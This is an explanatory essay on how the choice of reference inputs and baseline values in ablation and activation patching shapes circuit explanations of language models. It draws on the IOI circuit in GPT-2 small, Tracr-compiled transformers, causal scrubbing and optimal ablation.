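# Reference inputs in ablation and activation patching: are explanations of a neural network purely internal?

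## How ablation and patching work, and why each needs reference inputs

Ablation and activation patching are two closely related methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. In both, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites some of its internal activity partway through, and measures how much the output changes. If the behaviour breaks down, the researcher concludes that it depended on the overwritten part. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on these experiments to explain how language models arrive at their outputs.

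Ablation and patching overwrite part of a network's activity with a new value, which usually comes from the network's own activity on other inputs that the researcher chooses. The same part can look important with one choice of inputs and idle with another. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the resulting explanations are about the network alone. Some say that every such explanation holds only relative to the chosen inputs. Others argue that one replacement value is correct, or that the real explanation is the network's response to every possible replacement.

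Philosophers would ask whether the explanation is narrow or wide. A property is narrow if what is inside a system determines whether the system has it, and wide if the surroundings also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* draws this contrast for thoughts, and the encyclopedia's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses mosquito bites as an everyday example of a wide property. A surgeon could make an identical mark on the skin, but it would not be a mosquito bite because no mosquito made it. An outside cause alone does not make a property wide. Radiation can cause a cancer, for example, but the cancer is still an internal condition of the body.

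### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the experiments concern transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. After training, the network's weights are fixed, but its activations, the numbers each part produces along the way, vary with the input.

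Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that all the components share. The stream is a running total that starts with the embedding of each token, a list of numbers that represents it. Each component reads the stream, computes something and adds its result. Attention heads carry information between token positions, while MLP blocks, which consist of many simple units called neurons, work on one position at a time. Because every result is added to the same total, a head in an early layer can directly affect any component in a later layer.

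A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour.

### One patching experiment, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the most studied circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also applies the IOI task to newer models of up to 8 billion parameters.

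An IOI prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure produces this answer by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's ("Mary" minus "John"). Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

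A patching experiment also needs a corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so neither of the first two names is the obvious continuation. The literature calls these ABC prompts. To test a single head, say head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), a researcher proceeds as follows:

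1. Run the corrupted prompt and cache (save) the output of head 9.9 at every token position.
2. Run the clean prompt without interference and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but put the cached output in place of the head's own. Every later component recomputes its result from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the new logit difference and subtract it from the one in step 2.

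The researcher averages the result over many pairs of prompts, then repeats the procedure for the other heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 pairs and found that patching head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.294.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe contains 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads, including head 9.9, copy the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

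### Noising and denoising

The procedure above is noising, which inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run; denoising does the reverse. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe denoising as three runs: a clean run to cache activations, a corrupted run, and a second corrupted run in which the cached clean activation replaces one component's activation. They express the result as the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

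Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore warn against treating the two as mirror images. Suppose an output requires both component A and component B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough on its own, noising A has no effect while B still works, but denoising A restores the output.

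The gap is large for head 9.9. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head did, while noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. By contrast, noising the duplicate token heads hurts performance, but denoising only one of them has almost no effect, because its contribution depends on other heads that are still processing the corrupted prompt.

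The difference has an exact form. Write Y(p, q) for the logit difference when the network runs on prompt p while the head has the activation it would have on prompt q. Then:

- noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)
- denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, and for head 9.9 it is −2.281. Noising is now the default in the field, so most published importance scores include the interaction.

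### What goes in place of the activation

Zeroing a neuron and patching a head from another prompt look like different techniques, but Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a form that covers both. Let A be a component and a the value that replaces its activation. Then:

importance of A = average loss with A set to a − average loss with A left alone

The loss measures how far the output is from its target, which for Li and Janson is the full network's own prediction. The IOI experiment uses the fall in logit difference for the same purpose. After choosing the loss and the inputs to explain, a researcher only has to choose the value a, and the standard methods differ in how they set it. In the table, x is the input the network is processing.

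| Method | Value that replaces the activation | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The fixed value |
| Mean ablation | The component's average activation over a set of inputs | The set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on one input drawn at random, independently of x | The set to draw from |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its activation on an edited version of x that lacks the information the task needs | The rule for editing |
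| Gaussian-noise ablation | Its activation on x after random noise has blurred the embeddings of key tokens | The tokens and the amount of noise |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | The inputs and the loss to minimise over |

The IOI experiment above is counterfactual ablation in this scheme, but many papers call any replacement from another prompt "resample ablation". Some also add Gaussian noise to the component's activation instead of to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda add noise to the embeddings with three times the token embeddings' standard deviation, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution that with slightly less noise the network can still recover the right answer. The constant in optimal ablation has no closed formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They argue that the result is the best measure of a component's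 importance.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information in a component that varies across the reference inputs, and preserve whatever is constant across them. This is why Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts. A name occurs twice in every ordinary IOI prompt, so an average over those prompts would still carry the fact of the repetition, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They also averaged within each template separately to preserve grammatical information, since the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

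The editing rule in counterfactual ablation matters in the same way. Zhang and Nanda corrupt an IOI prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts still repeat a name, so patching between them traces information about which name is the indirect object and where it appears. It reveals little about how the network detects the repetition. To trace that, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a corruption that removes the repetition.

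Zero ablation needs no other inputs, and researchers still use it. Li and Subramani used it in their main experiments, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated them with mean ablation. But Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. If a head's output along some direction always lies between 9 and 11, later layers have adapted to a value near 10, so replacing it with zero gives them an extreme input instead of just removing the head's signal.

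Zero is a reference value too, but it depends on how the weights happen to divide up the computation, whereas a mean depends on a choice of inputs. Suppose an engineer rewrites the network so that a head adds a fixed vector v to its output and a constant term in the same layer subtracts v. The layer still adds the same sum to the residual stream on every input, so the network behaves as before. Zeroing the head now removes its v but leaves the subtraction in place, so zero ablation can give different results for the two versions. Mean and resample ablation give the same result for both, because the replacement value also shifts by v.

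### Faithfulness

The same replacement values serve to test a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how closely the output matches that of the full network. This closeness is the circuit's faithfulness. For the IOI task the usual score is the logit difference recovered:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (logit difference of the full network)

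Wang and colleagues used mean ablation over ABC prompts on attention heads only and did not ablate the MLP blocks. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which gives a score of 87%. A score above 100% would mean that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full network does, and a negative score would mean that it favours the wrong name.

The replacement value enters this formula through the numerator. In the version that Mueller and colleagues adopted for their benchmark, it enters the denominator too:

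faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) ÷ (score of the full network − score with everything ablated)

Here 0 means the circuit does no better than a network with every component ablated, and 1 means it matches the full network. The choice of replacement therefore affects both the zero point and the circuit's score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by always evaluating a circuit together with a "patching setting", which specifies what gets replaced and where the replacement values come from.

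### Test distribution and reference distribution

Arguments about ablation are hard to follow unless two sets of inputs are kept separate. The test distribution consists of the inputs on which a researcher wants to explain the network's behaviour. The reference distribution consists of the inputs that supply the replacement activations; zero ablation uses a fixed value instead. Wang and colleagues used IOI prompts as the test distribution and ABC prompts as the reference distribution.

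The two distributions can be much further apart than that. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and looked for circuits on 20 narrow tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They removed a neuron by freezing it at its average over the entire pretraining distribution of Python code. This average does not preserve the information that all examples of one task share, so the circuit has to supply more of it. The two distributions can also be the same, as in Li and Janson's definition of mean ablation, which takes the average over the same inputs on which they measure the loss.

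A new test distribution predictably brings a new explanation, because the behaviour to be explained has changed. A change in the reference distribution alone is harder to interpret, because the explanation may still differ even though the network and the inputs it has to handle are the same. This distinction can be disputed. Mueller and colleagues hold that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than simply producing the right name.

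Even with both distributions fixed, a researcher must choose how to pair clean inputs with corrupted ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the importance score as a function of the component, the clean input and the corrupted input, and conclude that it depends on the joint distribution of the two inputs. For example, a researcher could pair each IOI prompt with an ABC prompt from the same template, or with one from any template. Both experiments would use the same clean and corrupted prompts. But with mismatched templates, patching might replace a head's output at the position of a name with its output at the position of a verb, and the score would then reflect grammar as well as names.

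## The view that explanations are relative to an input distribution

On the first of the three views, a statement such as "head 9.9 matters for indirect object identification" is incomplete unless it specifies both the test distribution and the reference distribution. People who hold this view treat the choice of inputs as part of what the explanation claims, not as a flaw that better experiments would remove. Similarly, the result of a drug trial includes what the control group took. A drug may beat a placebo in one trial and do no better than the standard treatment in another, and the two results are consistent because they are different comparisons.

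### The inputs as part of the claim

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, build the inputs in from the start. They study localisation, which means finding the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour, and they define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset. With a different dataset, the researcher is explaining a different behaviour. A hypothesis in their framework has four parts:

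- a graph of the network's computation, at whatever level of detail the researcher picks
- a measure of how far apart two outputs are
- the components or paths that the researcher believes to be important
- a joint distribution over pairs of inputs, where the network runs on one input of each pair and the other supplies the replacement values

The researcher then tests the important set for faithfulness, just as for a circuit. Ideally the output would match the original exactly on every pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too strict for real networks, because a researcher would have to restrict the inputs severely or call nearly every component important. They instead use the average difference over the joint distribution, so a hypothesis can't be tested without specifying that distribution. They also decline to extend a good result to other inputs, because a path often contributes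 little only because of an accidental feature of the dataset, and may contribute a lot on a wider one.

This setup is still in use. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* defines a task as a distribution over prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success, so changing the distribution changes the task even if the rule stays the same.

Méloux and colleagues give the formal statement. As before, let Y(p, q) be the output score when the network runs on p while the component has its activation from q. The importance of a component e for a clean input x and a corrupted input x′ is:

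S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, x′) − Y(x, x)

This is the noising effect with the sign reversed. For one pair of inputs it has a definite value, which anyone can compute exactly by running the network. But a circuit has to account for a behaviour across many inputs, so researchers want the average score:

μ(e) = average of S(e, x, x′) over pairs (x, x′) drawn from a joint distribution D

Méloux and colleagues conclude that importance is "not a fixed property of the component". This conclusion combines two facts: the score varies from pair to pair, and its average depends on D. Using more pairs makes the estimate of μ(e) more stable but doesn't remove the dependence on D, because μ(e) has no value until someone specifies D. Méloux and colleagues study the two effects separately, as variance and robustness, and both were large enough in their experiments to change the resulting circuit. Only the dependence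 on D supports the view that explanations are relative to inputs, because a noisy measurement of a fixed property would also vary from pair to pair.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the results of patching, ablation and several related tests as averages over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. A researcher who suspects that an explanation fails in certain cases may sample those cases more heavily, then reweight the results so that they still estimate the declared average. This affects only how quickly the researcher gets an answer, whereas changing a declared distribution changes what the test measures. One of Asiaee's examples is a test that overwrites randomly chosen internal values with values from another input. If each value has a 10% chance of replacement, the test measures whether an explanation survives mild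 disturbance. Certifying this does not certify that the explanation survives the severe disturbance caused by a 50% chance of replacement.

### The dependence in a linear case

A very simple network shows exactly where the inputs enter. Suppose the output is wA + B, where A is the activation of the component under test, w is a fixed weight, and B is everything else. Replacing A leaves B alone. If the replacement value is A′, the output changes by w(A′ − A), and B cancels. Take the importance of the component to be the expected squared change:

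importance = w² × E[(A′ − A)²]

The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. Let A have mean m and variance v on the test inputs, and let the replacement have mean m′ and variance v′. Then A′ − A has mean m′ − m. If the replacement is independent of the test input, the variances add, which gives:

importance = w² (v + v′ + (m − m′)²)

The weights fix w, and they also fix the value of A on any given input. But the means and variances depend on which inputs the researcher uses. The standard methods are special cases:

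- **Zero ablation** sets m′ and v′ to 0, so the importance is w²(v + m²).
- **Mean ablation** sets v′ to 0, so the importance is w²(v + (m − m′)²). If the reference inputs come from the test distribution, this shrinks to w²v.
- **Resample ablation** from the test distribution has m′ = m and v′ = v, so the importance is 2w²v.

Statisticians know the resample result from measuring how much a predictive model relies on a variable. They shuffle that variable's values across the dataset and record how much the error grows. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that when a model adds up one term per variable, the error grows by twice the variance of the shuffled variable's term. Here the term is wA, whose variance is w²v, so the growth is 2w²v. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gets 2β² for a variable with coefficient β in a linear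 model, which is the same result when the variance is 1.

Now suppose w = 2 and the reference inputs come from the test distribution. On one set of inputs A is always 3, and on another it is 0 or 6 with equal chance. The mean of A is 3 in both sets, but the variance is 0 in the first and 9 in the second.

| Values of A | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
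| 0 or 6 | 72 | 36 | 72 |

The weights are the same throughout. In the first row, the component adds 6 to the output every time, yet mean and resample ablation give it zero importance because they replace 3 with 3. Zero ablation removes the 6 and gives the component a score of 36. In the second row, zero and resample ablation agree only because m² happens to equal v.

Changing the reference inputs alone can change the ablation results. The two rows don't establish this, because their test inputs also differ, and a critic could attribute the whole difference to the change in behaviour. Suppose instead that A is 3 on every test input. If A is always 5 on the reference inputs, mean and resample ablation both give 16. If A is 0 or 6 on them, mean ablation gives 0 and resample ablation gives 36. The network, the test inputs and everything the network does on those inputs are the same in both cases.

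The formula also assumes that the researcher pairs test and reference inputs at random. Otherwise it needs one more term, −2c inside the brackets, where c is the covariance of A and A′. For the inputs on which A is 0 or 6, random pairing gives an importance of 72. Pairing each test input with a reference input that has the same value of A gives 0, and pairing it with one that has the other value gives 144. The importance differs even though all three experiments use the same inputs in the same proportions. In practice, researchers often don't pair inputs at random, but build each corrupted prompt to reverse the answer of its clean partner.

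In a real network, a component's effect can also depend on the state of the rest of the network, as the interaction for head 9.9 showed. No single number then corresponds to w, and inputs affect the result in more ways than the formula includes.

### A transformer whose program is known

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained language model in advance, so when two ablation methods disagree, nobody can check whether one of them is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used networks built with *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that converts short, readable programs directly into the weights of a small transformer, without training. The researcher writes the program and so knows what the network computes.

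One of these programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the right output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program takes three lines:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

In the compiled transformer, an MLP block carries out the first line and one attention head carries out the other two. (The network has a second head and a second MLP block, but they do nothing.) The MLP block reads the tokens from the input and passes the marks to the head, which writes the answer to the output. The head also has a direct connection from the input, but uses it only to get each token's position, which it needs to tell which tokens came earlier.

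Whether the direct connection belongs in the circuit depends on the type of ablation. Take "y x z x w" as the test input and "z w w y x" as the reference input. Resample ablation replaces what the connection carries on the test input with what it carries on the reference input. This changes the token information, which the head doesn't use from this connection, but leaves the position information the same. The output stays exactly right, so this test leaves the connection out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information too. The head can then no longer determine which tokens came earlier, so the output is wrong and the connection is included in the circuit.

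Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) had already encountered this difference in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which compared three methods for finding circuits automatically. Their own method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose replacement changes the output by less than a set threshold. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can remove, and head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate. For X-Proportion, they defined the correct circuit as the connections that the network needs under zero ablation. But the methods searched with activations from other inputs, and none fully recovered that circuit. ACDC did poorly on X-Proportion and on a second compiled program, which reverses a list. When it searched with zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly.

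Miller and colleagues redrew the key to contain only the connections that the network needs under resample ablation. All three methods then recovered it perfectly for both programs. However, Miller and colleagues had also switched subnetwork probing and head importance scoring from ablating whole components to ablating single connections. ACDC had ablated single connections all along, so it gives the cleanest comparison. It scored badly when the key and the search used different ablations, and perfectly when both used zeros or both used resampling.

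Miller and colleagues conclude from this that "the ablation partly determines the task." The zero-ablation circuit is the true one if working out the positions is part of the task, while the resample circuit is the true one if the positions are given. A list of prompts doesn't show which task the researcher meant, so Miller and colleagues consider the best circuit for a set of prompts undefined until someone also specifies the ablation.

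In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues report that they randomised the position signals in the corrupted inputs for these programs, because otherwise the search missed every part of the circuit that depended only on position. This complicates the diagnosis of the earlier failures, since a search with randomised positions ought to find the direct connection. But it supports the general point and makes it more precise, because it shows that resample ablation can remove position information after all, if positions differ across the reference inputs.

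### What a replacement leaves in place

Both cases support the rule that mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference inputs. They also show that what is constant across the reference inputs survives only if the test inputs share it. In the linear case, where the test inputs were fixed at 3, ablation left the output unchanged when the reference inputs were also fixed at 3, but changed it when they were fixed at 5. In X-Proportion, the shared constant was position. In experiments on language models, it is usually something the researcher takes for granted, such as the grammar of the sentence, the language it is in, or the kind of answer it calls for.

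Heimersheim and Nanda treat this dependence on the choice of inputs as the main advantage of patching. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has to register the language, the landmark and that the answer should be a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that track the language, and may miss the components that recall the fact. This selectivity also limits what an experiment can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that tell the two politicians apart, but not a component that registers that the answer will be a country, because that is true of both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to change one thing at a time when exploring, and to vary everything the proposed circuit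 handles when testing it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found an apparent blind spot of this kind in GPT-2 small. They gave it prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, and the model put 88.1% of its probability on completing the range with another number. They then tested each attention head once by blurring the input with random noise and once by patching from a prompt with a different number.

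| Heads replaced | Chance of a number, noise | Chance of a number, different number |
|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

They speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model detect a number before the hyphen. Every patched prompt also has a number there, so patching preserves this information, while noise can destroy it. However, each head's effect is only a few percentage points, and part of the drop could occur because noise may push the network into states it never normally reaches. Still, there is good reason to include these heads when explaining why the model outputs a number at all, and to leave them out when explaining how it chooses between numbers.

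Miller and colleagues make the same distinction for indirect object identification. They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for a circuit that only picks the right name once the context calls for one. The second recommendation assumes that the mean is taken over prompts that all call for a name. A much broader mean, like the one Gao and colleagues took over Python code, would also remove most of the information that a name should come next.

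### Whether these are only different questions

An obvious objection is that explanations only seem relative to an input distribution because the questions are carelessly worded. Zero ablation is the right method for asking what the network needs in order to compute something from scratch, while resampling is the right method for asking what it uses to tell particular prompts apart. These are different questions, so it is unsurprising that they have different answers. On this view, each question has one right answer once it is stated clearly, and that answer is determined by the network.

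People who hold this view can accept nearly all of this. They don't think the answers conflict or that a researcher may pick whichever one is convenient. Once D is fixed, μ(e) has a single value, and a researcher can be wrong about it. They reply that anyone who makes this objection has already accepted their claim that the reference inputs are part of the question. When Méloux and colleagues vary the strength of the noise that corrupts a prompt, they describe weak noise as testing which components carry the effect of small deviations in the input, and strong noise as testing which carry the effect of large ones. They add that practitioners might hope to find the same circuit either way, but that the circuits differed in GPT-2 small.

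The careless wording also led Conmy and colleagues to grade their methods against the answer to a different question from the one the methods answered, even on a tiny network whose program they could read. The risk of such mistakes is greater when nobody can read the program. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two ablated in quite the same way. If two such studies report different circuits for the same task, the difference alone is not evidence that either is wrong.

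Two papers from 2026 put this reply into practice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends that every claim specify the exact quantity it is about, the kinds of intervention it covers, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines a circuit as patching-robust if it stays faithful across a continuous range of replacement activations, and gives a method for proving this. The proof covers only the stated range, but it rules out the possibility that the result depends on one unlucky value within that range.

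The objection does count against a bolder version of the view, on which a network has no mechanism apart from a choice of inputs. The arguments above don't establish that version. In the linear case, w was 2 whatever the inputs were. In X-Proportion, the two sides disagree about which connections to list, but agree on what the direct connection carries and what the head does with it. Miller and colleagues could explain the mismatch because they had read the program rather than inferring it from ablations. A defender can answer that trained networks come without a program, so researchers have to learn about them through experiments on particular inputs. But this limits what researchers can find out, and leaves open whether there is more to find. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues seem to assume that there is, since they write that without a ground truth nobody can say whether their noise results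 or their patching results are closer to the true mechanism.

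## The view that one baseline is correct

On this view, a trained network has a mechanism of its own, and some experiments may reveal it better than others. Results depend on the replacement value, or baseline, mostly because different baselines add different errors. A bad baseline disturbs the network in ways that have nothing to do with the component under test, much as a cold thermometer cools the liquid whose temperature it measures. People who hold this view expect a good enough baseline to reveal the mechanism, but they recommend different baselines.

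### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

One argument for a single baseline comes from Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of a behaviour instead of scoring one component. The researcher writes a simple program that the network supposedly implements and states which component carries out each step. The algorithm then makes every kind of replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is true, and checks whether the network still performs as well on average.

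The team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the details in a series of posts. The main post, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, uses the example of a model that takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. On the proposed explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their answers, and C is irrelevant. This allows two kinds of replacement:

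- On the input (5, 6, 7), A may take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
- C may take its activation from any input in the dataset.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each component, it picks an input at random from those the explanation treats as interchangeable. If performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The explanation may still be wrong if performance doesn't drop, because the test checks only which inputs are interchangeable at each step. Redwood Research accepts that the test can't rule out every false explanation.

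The replacement for C is resample ablation. Redwood Research defends it by arguing that when we say a component doesn't matter, we should mean that the network may depend on the usual spread of the component's activations, but not on which activation goes with which input. This is more reasonable than claiming that the network never uses the activation at all, since inserting an enormous number would wreck almost any real network. Resampling tests the more reasonable claim directly, because over many runs the component's activations keep their usual distribution but lose any connection to the input.

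Zero and mean ablation also change the distribution, so they effectively test a slightly different network. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* makes three objections to them, one of which is that they take the network off-distribution in an arbitrary way. For example, if a component's activations lie on a ring, their mean is at the centre, where no input puts them.

Such an unfamiliar value can also move the performance score in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting an irrelevant component to its mean raises the predictions. Mean ablation then lowers performance on inputs where the predictions are usually too high, which makes the component look useful, and improves performance where they are usually too low, which makes it look harmful.

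The last objection is that a constant removes variation the network may need. The appendix gives the hypothetical example of a network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but if M2 is off, a third module, M3, takes over and does almost as well. Zeroing M2 brings in M3, so performance barely changes and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling M2 leaves it on but gives it values from other inputs. Performance then drops, which shows the network was relying on M2.

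### Deleting information and inserting it

Critics of resampling can read that drop differently, because the network not only lost the information in M2 but also received false information in its place. Miller and colleagues describe a case in Pythia 2.8B, a language model that can name the sport a famous athlete plays. When the model had three sports to choose from, its accuracy under mean ablation was 33%, which is chance. Under resample ablation it was 0%, because the inserted activations pushed the model towards a particular wrong sport.

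Li and Janson separate two harmful effects of ablating a component, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the harm from losing what the component conveyed about the input, and spoofing is the harm from misleading information in the replacement value. That value may make the network process the input as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with what the other components convey, and so produce later activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson hold that only deletion measures how important the component is.

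They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%, and the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete confidence, and the loss is infinite.

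### The optimal constant

To isolate deletion, Li and Janson ask how well the network could have performed on a task without the component. This requires what they call total ablation, in which the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input, x, and so carries no information about it. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling at random from the test distribution are all total. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the replacement comes from an edited version of x and may still carry useful information about x.

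If one total ablation hurts the network more than another, the extra harm can't come from deletion, since both remove everything the component conveyed about x. Li and Janson therefore look for the total ablation that does the least harm. For each constant a, define:

g(a) = average loss over the test inputs with the component fixed at a

The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest. The loss gap is the ablated network's average loss minus the full network's. A short proof shows that no total ablation has a smaller gap than a*:

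1. Any total ablation draws its replacement value A from some distribution, independently of the input. Zero and mean ablation draw the same value every time.
2. Because of this independence, the average loss in the cases where A equals a is g(a). The average loss overall is therefore the average of g(A).
3. By definition, g(A) is never below g(a*), so its average can't be below g(a*) either.

In the linear example from the previous section, a* is the component's mean over the test inputs. But when the output depends on the component in a highly nonlinear way, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

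Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. The table's middle column gives the optimal gap as a percentage of each method's gap, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
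|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

If everything above the optimal gap is spoofing, then spoofing accounts for about 89% of the typical component's score under zero ablation, 82% under resampling and 67% under mean ablation. These figures are the best evidence that much of the disagreement between baselines is error. A component may score high under zero ablation mainly because the zero value is a misleading input to the rest of the network.

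The rank correlations are weaker evidence. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard of comparison because an edited prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, so its activations are usually consistent with the rest of the network. But a researcher also has to choose how to edit the prompt, so agreement with counterfactual ablation shows only that a method matches another chosen baseline. The two methods also differ more than they appear to in the table. The average counterfactual gap across components was 0.0296, over eight times the average optimal gap of 0.0035, so they must disagree widely for some components.

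Li and Janson also tested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that they found by automatic search had a gap only 29% smaller than the hand-made circuit's. Under each of the other ablations they tried, the search found circuits with fewer connections and a gap 84–85% smaller. They argue that a circuit studied so carefully ought to score well, so if it scores badly under some ablation, the ablation is probably at fault. This argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is close to correct.

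### Whether the least harm is the right measure

The proof shows that a* gives the smallest gap, but not that the smallest gap is the right measure of importance. For example, in the network with three modules, M3 takes over when M2 is set to zero, so performance barely drops. Since a* must do at least as well as zero, it gives M2 almost no importance, while resampling gives M2 high importance. Both results are accurate, because the network normally uses M2 but could do almost as well without it. Someone who wants to know how the network produces its answer needs the resampling result, and the a* result is for predicting what the network could do without M2.

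Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation may bring in mechanisms that the network was not already using for the task. They think this is unlikely to matter much for complex tasks, since keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But their own test case is a partial counterexample, because GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over from the name movers on the IOI task when those are ablated.

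Optimal ablation can also err by overstating a component's importance. If a component always conveys something definite, there may be no neutral value to replace it with. Even the best constant will then mislead the network to some extent, so the optimal gap will still include some spoofing. Li and Janson acknowledge this too, and say there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is correct.

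### A practical defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues make a more modest case for the mean. Most weights in their Python models are zero, so each neuron has few connections and circuits are easier to read. To find a circuit, they search for the smallest set of nodes (mostly single neurons and channels) that performs a task well when they mean-ablate everything else.

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and that some version of it will be necessary for full confidence. Causal scrubbing requires that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. To test this, they restricted each node in a circuit to two values, and found that performance often remained good, but not on every task. Causal scrubbing also requires that an irrelevant node could take any value it has in the training data. In early experiments, they found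 this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

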